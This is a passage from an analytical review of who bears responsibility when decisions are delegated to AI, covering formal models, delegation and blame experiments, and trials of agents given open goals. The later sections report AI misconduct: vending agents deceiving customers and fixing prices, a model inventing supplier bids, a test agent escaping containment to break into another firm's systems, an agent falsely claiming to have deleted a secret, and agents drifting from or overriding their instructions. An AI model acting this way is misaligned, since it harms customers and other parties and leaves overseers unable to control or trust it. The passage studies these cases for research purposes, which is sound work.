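Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, reach almost the opposite conclusion by asking who could have prevented an outcome instead of who could have predicted it. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Their main theorem is about yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far. For these decisions, a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if, however events unfold, there is a point at which one participant could have settled the matter either way. They call this an elected dictatorship.

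In one of their examples, a dean avoids an unpopular decision by passing it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. None of the three is responsible, because none could have guaranteed the result alone. The dean is responsible however the committee votes, because the dean could have decided alone. By the same reasoning, a board that could have kept the decision about the dialysis unit is responsible for the closure at levels A, B and C. Enlarging the committee would not make any of its members responsible, which fits the usual worry about many hands better than Tibebu and Shemtaga's result does.

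Requiring two signatures can leave nobody responsible for a failure to act. Naumov and Tao describe a missile launch in which two officers must turn their keys together. Either officer can prevent the launch, so both are responsible if it happens. Neither can guarantee it alone, so nobody is responsible if it doesn't happen, not even an officer who refused to turn the key. If the health authority required a manager and a medical director to approve every closure at the same time, both would be responsible for a bad closure, but neither would be responsible for keeping a dangerous unit open.

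*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines diffusion as two or more participants being responsible for the same outcome, as both officers are for a launch. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang, 2025) notes that having a single decision-maker avoids both diffusion and gaps. The health authority could avoid both by having one official decide on closures alone, but that official would need time to understand each closure.

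Being able to prevent something is a weak test of responsibility when prevention means refusing everything. The manager with 300 changes a week could have kept the dialysis unit open by rejecting all of them, so under this test the manager is responsible for the closure along with the board. Naumov and Tao add that when people lack information, a person must also know how to prevent the outcome. This excuses someone who draws the wrong straw, but not the manager, who knows that rejecting every change would keep the unit open. By this reasoning, an employer could blame the manager for all 273 changes that went ahead, although the manager actually decided only 30 of them.

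## Experiments on people who delegate and people who judge them

The formal models take people's motives as given. Experiments can test whether people behave worse when they act through someone else, how responsible they feel afterwards, and whom onlookers punish.

### Setting a goal instead of giving an order

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people a chance to earn money by lying, either directly or through a machine. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in US cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60.

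In study 1, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. Chance decided which of four methods each person used:

| Method | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Report each roll in person | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Write a rule for each of the six possible rolls | Every rule gave the true number | About 75% |
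| Choose one of three sets of examples to train the program | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Choosing the accuracy end | About 15% |

Study 2 had 801 participants, and those with a program could choose whether to use it. About half used it, whichever method they had, and their honesty followed the same pattern. Study 1 is the better test of cause and effect because people who choose to delegate may be less honest to begin with.

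The 15 per cent figure is not good evidence that the other 85 per cent of participants cheated. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only the accuracy end as honest. They counted the profit end as full cheating and the five settings in between as partial cheating. Someone who set the dial at random would therefore look honest one time in seven, or 14 per cent, which is almost the share they found. Some participants may have picked a middle setting just because it looked moderate. Still, the pattern also held when the researchers compared the totals reported instead of the categories, and when they relabelled the dial to run from not prioritising profit at all to fully prioritising it, so the dial probably did make people less honest.

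Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Most people want to think of themselves as honest, so lying bothers them even if nobody finds out. Someone who writes "if the roll is 3, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to work out how to make the money, without asking for any particular false report.

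Two findings complicate this explanation. Writing explicit rules gives people no deniability, yet honesty still fell by 20 points, which the researchers had not expected. They also asked participants about their moral emotions but could draw no clear conclusion from the answers. Deniability is therefore an inference from how people behaved. Some participants may have failed to think about what maximising profit would involve, rather than wanted an excuse.

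The dial resembles level B, where the board sets an aim and the system finds the means. A board that would never vote to take dialysis away from 40 people might tell a system to prevent as many deaths as possible and not ask how. But the participants made money from the lies, while board members gain little from a closure except relief from having to make the decision.

The results were milder when people gave instructions in ordinary sentences, as they now mostly do with AI systems. In study 3, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a language model. They classified about 25 per cent of their instructions as asking for some cheating, a share similar to that for the rules in the first two studies, although independent raters put the figure at 40 per cent. Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. In study 4, which used a 35 per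 cent tax that went to the Red Cross, the researchers found a small difference. People wanted human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of their income on average, and machines 82.9 per cent. Vague ways of giving instructions thus seem to do more harm than using a machine as the agent.

The agents themselves differed much more. When the instructions asked for full cheating, human agents complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating the most. Three of the four models still usually cheated when given more general reminders about honesty.

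Those models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All are now old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current systems. The results on human refusals are less likely to be out of date, and they give some support to Livermore's argument that an organisation loses a safeguard when it replaces staff who might object to their orders.

### Delegating to another person

Economists saw similar behaviour long before people could delegate to chatbots. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) report three experiments in which people repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. People didn't have to tell an agent to be selfish, because they could hire the agents who gave least.

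Köbis and colleagues found something similar when they let people choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. At level C, a health board could similarly pick a system known to favour an aim the board would be embarrassed to propose.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, added punishment. They put people in groups of four with 20 points to divide. Player A could give everyone five points, or split the points so that A and B got nine each and the other two got one each. A could also let B choose. One of the other two players could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group.

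When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, B received most of the punishment and A almost none, although A had handed the choice to someone who stood to gain from unfairness. People in A's position evidently expected this, since they delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it was not. When Bartling and Fischbacher had people play ten rounds, the pattern of punishment stayed the same and delegation became more common.

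In another version, A could delegate only to a die, which had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split. This spared A some of the punishment, but less than delegating to a person did. It is hard to say whether an AI system is more like B or the die, because it weighs options as B does but has no money to lose. If the bereaved families see the system as another B, the board will escape most of their anger, but it will escape less if they see the system as a die.

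Bartling and Fischbacher could predict punishment better from how much each player's move had raised the probability of the unfair outcome than from measures based on the outcome or the players' intentions. By that standard, a board that chose a system almost certain to close small units would bear a good deal of responsibility before the system had decided anything. But the families would judge the board this way only if they knew what it had known about the system.

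Blame-shifting can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told recipients how much money they would get. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily for unfair decisions announced by the spokesperson, partly because of how the spokesperson delivered the news. A board that made a decision itself and sent a manager to announce it might therefore be punished more than one that delegated the decision.

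### How responsible people feel

Even when nobody can punish them, people may hold back if they feel that the result is their own doing. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied this feeling through intentional binding, an effect in which people who deliberately cause something tend to perceive their action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Researchers can therefore look for a sense of agency by asking people to estimate the short interval between the two.

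In the first experiment, 35 people pressed a key, which caused a beep. A computer then spoke a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. People underestimated the time between their key press and the beep, as they would if they felt they had caused the beep. They overestimated the time between the spoken command and the movement, which suggests that they felt no agency over the final result.

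In the second experiment, 47 people played a game in which a character moved left or right to win or lose points. Sometimes they chose the direction with an arrow key, and the computer repeated it aloud. Otherwise they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Either way, they showed binding for the computer's command but not for the character's movement.

Their considered judgements were different. When Didion and colleagues asked people how far they had caused the movement, they mostly took credit if they had chosen the direction but not if they had pressed the space bar, even when they won points. An instruction such as "cut avoidable deaths" falls somewhere between choosing the direction and pressing the space bar, since it specifies the board's goal but not which unit should close. Board members who gave it may not feel instinctively that they closed the dialysis unit,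 and might have to think carefully before concluding that they had a part in it.

The samples were small and the outcomes trivial. People who could choose a direction picked the winning one 99 per cent of the time, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have admitted causing a loss. The effect is not specific to computers. Didion and colleagues modelled their first experiment on one by Pfister and colleagues, in which one person's key press prompted another person to press a second key. Neither person showed binding for the result of the second press.

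People can also feel that a decision is theirs when it came largely from an AI. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who had followed an AI model's reasoning on a moral question said in interviews that they had used it as a guide to the "correct" answer. They still regarded the decision as their own, and one said, "I felt that the authorship was mine". A manager who approved 273 budget changes in a week but understood only 30 might sincerely feel the same about all of them. The manager would probably accept blame readily but be unable to explain most of the changes.

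People can accept more responsibility when they work with an AI system than when they work with another person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to imagine a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loan applications, for example by rejecting members of a protected group. They were not told which member was at fault. In the first of four studies, people who imagined being in the team rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 if their teammate was an AI and 40.8 if it was another person. The difference was about 10 points in two later studies. When people judged somebody else in the team, the difference ranged from 9 to 14 points.

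Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as a constrained tool, so they assumed the human had the real discretion. This would help explain what scholars call the moral crumple zone, where blame for a machine's failure falls on the nearest human operator. The evidence is limited, because the researchers did not register their predictions in advance and every story was about bank loans. The study also compared an AI teammate only with a human one, so someone who would accept 41 per cent of the responsibility with a colleague and 48 per cent with an AI might still accept all of it when working alone.

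### How onlookers divide the blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, came closest to testing the three levels of delegation. They told people about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a conversation with a user. The story varied in how much the AI had decided for itself, and about 50 people read each version. They rated blame from 0 to 100, separately for the user and the AI:

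| Version of the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Blame on the user fell sharply once the AI chose the means, and did not fall further when it also chose the goal. Part of the drop must reflect what the users intended, since the first ordered a crime and the second made an innocent request. That part would have happened even if they had been instructing a human. A board might therefore escape less of the public's blame at level B than the drop suggests, and might gain nothing more by moving to level C. At level A the board meant no harm when it voted to close the dialysis unit, so its blame might start well below 87.

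Readers still blamed people more than machines for the same conduct. In another version, the AI asked for money and the human decided to hack the banks. Readers gave that human 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice.

People blamed the user less when the story included other parties. One version added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Ratings of the user fell, even though this version also said that the user had left the system unsupervised, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. In a further version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Blame on the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. People rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. An institution might therefore attract less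 blame just by describing its system as a collection of parts from different suppliers.

Nyilasy and colleagues found that an AI partner increases people's responsibility, while Carro and Lagnado found that an independent AI reduces it. These results may be consistent if responsibility depends on how much freedom people think the system had. At level A, the health authority's scheduler looks like a tool, so people would blame the humans around it. At levels B and C, the system visibly makes its own choices, and people may blame it instead.

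### Paying to punish

Survey respondents give up nothing by calling someone blameworthy, so stated blame may not predict what people will do about it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) required evaluators to give up their own points to punish someone. Decision-makers first chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some had read advice from a person or from GPT-4 that urged one option or the other. Then 633 evaluators, a representative American sample, could spend up to 20 points on punishing each choice, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

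Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice, and 4.34 points if the decision-maker had been advised to be selfish. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth. It made no difference whether the advice came from the AI (4.33 points) or from a person (4.35). Evaluators rated decision-makers as slightly more responsible after following an AI than after following a person, by 2 points on a scale of 100, but did not spend more on punishing them.

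An AI adviser therefore excused the decision-makers about as much as a human adviser did, but neither excused them much. The decision-makers had kept the final choice, as a board does when it votes on a system's proposal. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, A gave the choice to someone else and escaped almost all the punishment. Neither experiment tested giving the choice itself to an AI system, as a board does at level B.

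### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as one where an AI system deleted a business's data. Each juror judged two cases and divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person using it and the AI. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system could not legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

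Three jurors started with the same split, giving 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, but they removed the AI's share in different ways. The first added it all to the company's share. The second raised the other three shares roughly in proportion, to 12 per cent for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user. The third settled on 25 per cent for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user, which more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's.

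If the company should answer fully for its system, some of the AI's fault went to the wrong people in 71 of 97 cases (73 per cent). This counts the second juror as well as the third. If raising everyone's share in proportion is acceptable, the figure is 26 of 95 cases (27 per cent). The lower figure is better evidence that jurors actively moved blame onto the victim or user, because proportional scaling may just be the easiest way to make the numbers add up to 100 again. However, every juror received the instruction about the AI, so no comparison group shows how much their answers would have changed if they had simply answered twice.

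In the dialysis case, people who want to blame the system but learn that they cannot might put more blame on the patients who missed or gave up treatment. Responsibility would then shift to the people with the least say in the decision, whom discussions of developers and overseers tend to leave out.

### When delegation does no harm, or helps

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an overview of this field, finds that delegation leads to more selfishness or cheating in some experiments and to fairer behaviour in others. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found that delegation helped people work together. Each person in a group of six started with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached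 120 units by the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise there was a 90 per cent chance that they would all lose it.

Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves. When each person chose a simple program to play all ten rounds for them, 13 of 15 groups reached it, and when people adjusted the program's rules themselves, seven of eight did. The samples are small. If the 15 groups that chose a program had succeeded at the same rate as those that played for themselves, ten would have reached the target, only three fewer than did. Earnings also became more unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves.

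Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the programs worked as commitment devices. A player who feels cheated in round four may stop contributing out of anger, whereas a program keeps to the plan. They also describe work by de Melo and colleagues, who found that people acted more fairly through programmed agents than in person. People also acted more fairly when they had no agent but had to state in advance what they would do in every situation. The improvement may therefore be due more to planning ahead than to the machine.

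This experiment comes closer than the others to testing long-term decision authority, because players handed over ten linked decisions and could not step in. It suggests that delegating this way could help a health board keep a five-year prevention programme going through a bad winter. But the players knew the rules and the target, and being unable to step in helps only if the plan is good. If the system decided to close the dialysis unit, the board could not stop it.

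It is less clear why people lied more when they wrote rules for a die-roll program but not when they planned ahead for a common fund. One likely reason is that a selfish plan for the fund put their own money at risk, because the whole group could lose everything, while cheating in the die-roll task was simply profitable. If so, the effect of delegation depends heavily on whether the delegator shares in the harm, and board members who live in the city would bear little of the harm from closing a rural unit.

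*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) examined how people respond when someone else's decisions are delegated to AI. In the experiment, 3,552 people played five economic games with a partner whose decisions ChatGPT sometimes made. They were less generous and cooperative when they knew ChatGPT was deciding, and 62 per cent trusted their partner in that case, compared with 74 per cent when the partner decided. The partner was still a real person who gained or lost money, so people's response to ChatGPT also hurt the partner.

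But people treated a partner who had chosen to use ChatGPT about as well as one to whom the computer had assigned it at random, with scores of 0.53 and 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour. In a questionnaire, they mostly said that delegating was appropriate. Partners delegated slightly more often when they could do so in secret, in 41 per cent of decisions instead of 38. These results suggest that disapproval alone may do little to discourage people from delegating, though they do not show how delegators themselves behave.

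People may even prefer AI for some moral tasks. In five studies, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*) found that people rated AI above humans for upholding rules that someone else had set, because they assumed it had no ulterior motives. This supports using the scheduler at level A, where the board wrote the rules, but the argument does not extend to a system that decides what the rules are for.

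### What the remaining human check adds

Experiments on automation bias suggest that a person who can overrule an AI system may not notice when they should. Automation bias is a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, either by following a wrong recommendation or by missing a problem the system did not flag.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. Expertise helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The manager who reviews 300 budget changes has nothing like a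 scan to check them against, and is unlikely to know as much about dialysis as these radiologists knew about breast scans.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. This shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and appeared mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. People and AI did relatively better together at creating things such as text. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

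A board has most reason to delegate when the system is better than its staff, but that is also when staff review is least likely to improve the average decision. A human check may still be worth having. The experiments mostly measured average performance, and a reviewer who spoils a few good decisions but stops one disastrous closure could do more good than harm. Susienka's and Walton's reasons for wanting a person to decide also don't depend on accuracy. But a board that keeps a reviewer only for accuracy should first test whether the reviewer is better than the system at spotting some kind of mistake.

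Social pressure may also encourage reviewers to defer. In the punishment experiment by Leib and colleagues, evaluators spent 6.12 points punishing people who were selfish after advice to be generous, compared with 5.41 when there had been no advice. They even punished generous people slightly more for ignoring selfish advice, spending about 2.2 points instead of 1.9. The second difference is tiny, but it suggests that people dislike seeing advice ignored, even when the advice was bad. A manager who rejects the system's advice and turns out to be wrong can expect more blame than one who made the same mistake unaided, while one who accepts bad advice can expect somewhat less.

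### From die rolls to a health budget

The stakes in these experiments were small. In the die-roll task, people could gain at most 25 cents by lying. They might be more careful with a decision that could kill someone, but they might also want an excuse more. Bartling and Fischbacher's players delegated far more when they could be punished, which suggests that a board facing angry families could be more tempted to delegate than someone with a few cents at stake.

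Most participants also made a single decision, or a short series in one sitting. Bartling and Fischbacher's ten rounds and the ten rounds of the common-fund game took about an hour. Over five years, a board would see the results of its system's choices and could learn to distrust the system or stop paying attention, but the experiments offer little help in predicting which it would do.

The participants were individuals spending their own money or judging strangers. A health board has lawyers, minutes and a duty to consult, which could make plausible deniability harder to maintain, but it also has many members, each of whom can assume that someone else has asked the difficult questions. In the studies by Köbis and colleagues that used written instructions, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, but a manager whose employer has already bought the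 system may not have that option.

The goals were also simple. People chose between accuracy and profit on a dial, or between a few programs with known behavior. Those who set the dial to profit could roughly predict the result, but a board that asks a system to decide what a region's health service is for could hardly do so. Only the readers of Carro and Lagnado's stories considered a machine that chose its own goal, and they judged someone else's conversation with it without having to decide whether to hand over the choice themselves.

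## Trials and records of AI agents given open goals or long tasks

Researchers have observed AI agents given no goal, or one broad goal to pursue for a simulated year. In these trials people leave choices to the agent, but little depends on the result. Records of everyday use come from real work, where a person has nearly always set the goal.

### Agents with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six AI models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the note it wrote at the end of one cycle became its starting point for the next. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but had no other way to act. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

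| Model | Built a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 invented a search algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote a program to test it and then looked for bugs, although it could not run the program. In another run, Gemini wrongly predicted what it would do next, then planned a better experiment.

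The consistency of the OpenAI models and Claude Opus 4.1 is unlikely to be due to chance. If every run had been equally likely to follow any of the three patterns, there would have been only about a 2 per cent chance of three or more of the six models each following the same pattern in every run. But Szeider kept the randomness in the models' output low, which makes a model more likely to behave the same way each time. The instructions may also have encouraged introspection, because they described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and asked it to write private notes to itself. Szeider suggests that training data and model design explain the differences between models, but did not test this.

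AI Digest runs a public experiment called the AI Village, which gives agents from several developers computers, email and a shared chat. Its *Each agent* (2025) covers a week in December when an organiser told each agent to choose its own goal. Two Claude models corresponded with people about philosophy, and DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of the village's activity. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 started emptying their inboxes, which the organiser had suggested as a side task. Two Gemini models catalogued what they took to be faults in their computers, until the organiser told them on the second day that most of the faults were their own mistakes.

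The agents chose their own goals again in February 2026. According to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), many of them documented the village, compiling a timeline of 487 events from its history and a handbook that grew from seven sections to more than 45 in a day. One Claude model wrote 52 essays, mostly about how agents work together. Others stayed close to their previous assignment, a park clean-up, and wrote guides to organising more clean-ups. The model families were harder to tell apart than in Szeider's trial, since Claude models built software tools as well as writing essays. A Claude model wrote both of AI Digest's summaries, and AI Digest warns that they might contain inaccuracies.

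The agents' recent work and what a person had recently told them seem to have affected their choices. A health authority that asked a system to choose its aims might likewise get aims that reflected whatever filled its files, such as shorter waits if most of the files were about waiting times for surgery.

### How far training sets the goal

If training supplies a goal when nobody specifies one, some responsibility for that goal moves to the developer. Szeider's results fit this idea, but they also fit other explanations. A more direct test is to give the model an instruction that conflicts with a value it probably learned in training, and see which it follows.

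Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding models a standing rule and then 12 programming tasks in a row. One rule required the agent to pass on users' records without anonymizing them, because analysts needed the detail. In some runs, the code included comments with privacy arguments against the rule. In other runs, the rule protected privacy and the comments contained arguments for more useful data.

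GPT-5 mini followed the rule against anonymising until the comments appeared, and then broke it almost every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards protecting privacy. Both models broke the rule protecting privacy only occasionally at most, whatever the comments recommended. GPT-5 mini at first always followed another rule that put speed ahead of security checks, but when there were comments against that rule, it was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, dropped privacy protection in response to comments requesting better data.

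The two directions are not perfectly matched, since the threat of a regulatory fine is a better reason to break a rule than a complaint about lost accuracy. Saebo and colleagues also did only limited causal analysis. But training probably also determines which reasons a model treats as good enough to override its instructions, so it could affect a health authority's priorities even at level B. A system told to cut avoidable deaths might protect privacy by not linking patients' records, and the board would get a programme based on a trade-off it had never made.

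After training a system, developers can still affect what it does. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When a researcher asked it about a media owner jailed in Hong Kong, the company's service cut off the answer with an "unknown error". The researcher had set an ordinary task and could see only that it had failed.

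Some developers publish the behaviour they are aiming for. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to pursue only goals that follow from the instructions they receive. If a board asks such a model to choose a region's health aims, the instruction leaves nearly everything open, so the aims have to come from somewhere else. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on values and judgement that Anthropic hopes the model will hold as its own. In it, Anthropic urges extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back, and wants to avoid doing so for now wherever possible.

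These documents can shift responsibility toward the developer or toward whoever delegates to the system. A developer that deliberately gives a model values shares responsibility for the aims those values lead to, and may be the only party able to explain why it chose them. Whether a court would hold it liable is a separate question. But a board that knows of Anthropic's warning and still gives a system ten years of authority that the board cannot practically withdraw has less excuse than one that was not warned.

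Published intentions are imperfect evidence of what a model will do, so a careful board would also run its own tests. Szeider's method is simple enough to copy. The board could give each candidate system the same open instruction 20 times and record which aims it chooses. If one system chooses years of healthy life as its aim in 18 runs, a board that buys it has more or less chosen that aim, and much of the responsibility moves back to the board.

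### Holding a goal and changing it

At level B the board has set the goal and needs the system to keep to it for five years. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to stray from its original goal over time. The agents ran a simulated investment fund that had to choose between high profits and low emissions. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but all four models strayed to some degree.

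Newer models keep to their goals much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise the fund's profits for 30 simulated quarters while messages from stakeholders urged them to care about emissions. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, kept to the goal with only minor fluctuations.

The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund for 30 quarters and drifted from its goal, then another model continued from its records for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal. Over five years, a health authority would probably replace its model several times, and each new model would inherit its predecessors' records and mistakes.

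Some models also had trouble when the goal changed. In one test, Menon and colleagues edited the original instructions after 15 quarters to replace the profit goal with an emissions goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting did much better. A board that announced a new goal to its system might have more success. But the power to revise the goal is most of the control that a board keeps at level B, so it should test that power before relying on it.

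Another test combined a planned change of goal with a change of model. Most of the newer models identified the new goal and spent each quarter's new money on it, but left the old investments in place. If a health system behaved this way after its board adopted equality as its aim, it might fund new rural clinics while programmes that served the old aim kept most of the budget. The board would see spending that matched its decision and could easily miss how little of the budget had moved.

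### Profit at other people's expense

An agent that sticks to a broad goal can cause a different kind of harm. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a study by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, with the testing company Andon Labs. They gave 20 models a simulated vending machine business and told them to maximise profits for a year. Each agent started with $500 and a few snacks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints.

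Agents denied refunds by describing defects as normal, invented company policies to avoid returns, and fixed prices with competitors. Soltes considers the misconduct deliberate. The agents also had to pay for the computing they used to think, and some began dismissing refund requests without reviewing them.

Nobody had told the agents to break rules or forbidden them to. The article mentions no comparison group that was given such a ban, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem came from the goal and how much from the missing limits. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, an explicit ban reduced dishonesty more than general reminders to be honest did, and a ban might have helped here.

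The problem has continued with newer models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a test in Andon Labs' simulation in which Claude Opus 5 finished the year with a record average balance of $11,182 but sometimes made up bids from suppliers.

A year earlier, the company's own business agents had made the opposite mistake. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that they regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none made a meaningful profit even though staff often stepped in. The models and setting were different, so the comparison proves little about either. But in both cases, the owner had not specified how to weigh customers' interests against its own profit, and the agents made that decision themselves.

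One broad goal led to harm outside a simulation. DeBardeleben recounts that in July 2026, an agent OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for solutions to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no person had directed each step. DeBardeleben argues that the agent never abandoned its objective, and traces the episode to human choices at OpenAI, which had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

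Responsibility is fairly easy to trace in that case because OpenAI developed and deployed the system and set its goal. It is harder to trace when a shop buys a vending agent from someone else. Soltes suggests that the most straightforward answer may be to hold the supervising manager responsible, assuming the manager will monitor the system, but adds that many of the promised savings disappear if a person must check every decision. A company could try to keep those savings by holding the manager responsible without giving them time to monitor the system.

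### Whose instructions count

People who delegate to an AI system also assume that it knows who it is acting for. Shapira and colleagues tested this by giving six agents email accounts, chat and control of their own computers. Each agent had an owner, and for two weeks 20 researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

The agents often served whoever was talking to them. One gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. The same agent disabled its own email program to protect another outsider's secret, and claimed to have deleted the secret although the email was still on the server. After a third researcher complained about a breach of privacy, it agreed to leave the chat server, but when its owner told it to stay, it obeyed immediately. Although the owner was formally in charge throughout, they could control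 the agent only when they were present.

The agents did refuse some requests, such as forging the sender of an email or altering stored messages. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that serious failures were possible, not to measure how often they happen. Still, Menon and colleagues found a similar weakness in a simpler test, in which an agent's standing instructions set one goal and a later user message asked for the opposite. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the standing instructions every time, but the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did.

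In a health authority, a hospital manager who wrote to the AI system every day might influence the authority's budget more than the board did. Responsibility would then shift to the manager, who is neither the developer nor an overseer and might not realise how much influence the emails had.

Shapira and colleagues list several parties who could be blamed after an agent destroyed its owner's email setup. An outsider asked for it, the agent did it, and the owner had not restricted who could give the agent orders. The makers of the agent software had given it unrestricted access to the computer, and the model's developer had trained a model that gave in to pressure. Shapira and colleagues do not settle who was to blame. They also argue that current models cannot reliably tell an instruction from other text they read, so the owner, who seems the easiest to blame, could not have removed the risk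 even by being careful.

These agents made little use of their freedom. They could schedule their own work but very rarely did, and they tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owner had told them to act independently. Faulty scheduling software may explain some of this, though the pattern continued after repairs. In one exception, a researcher told two agents to keep answering each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and, without being asked, designed a set of rules for coordinating agents.

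### How a team settles a trade-off

Companies increasingly give larger jobs to several agents at once. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

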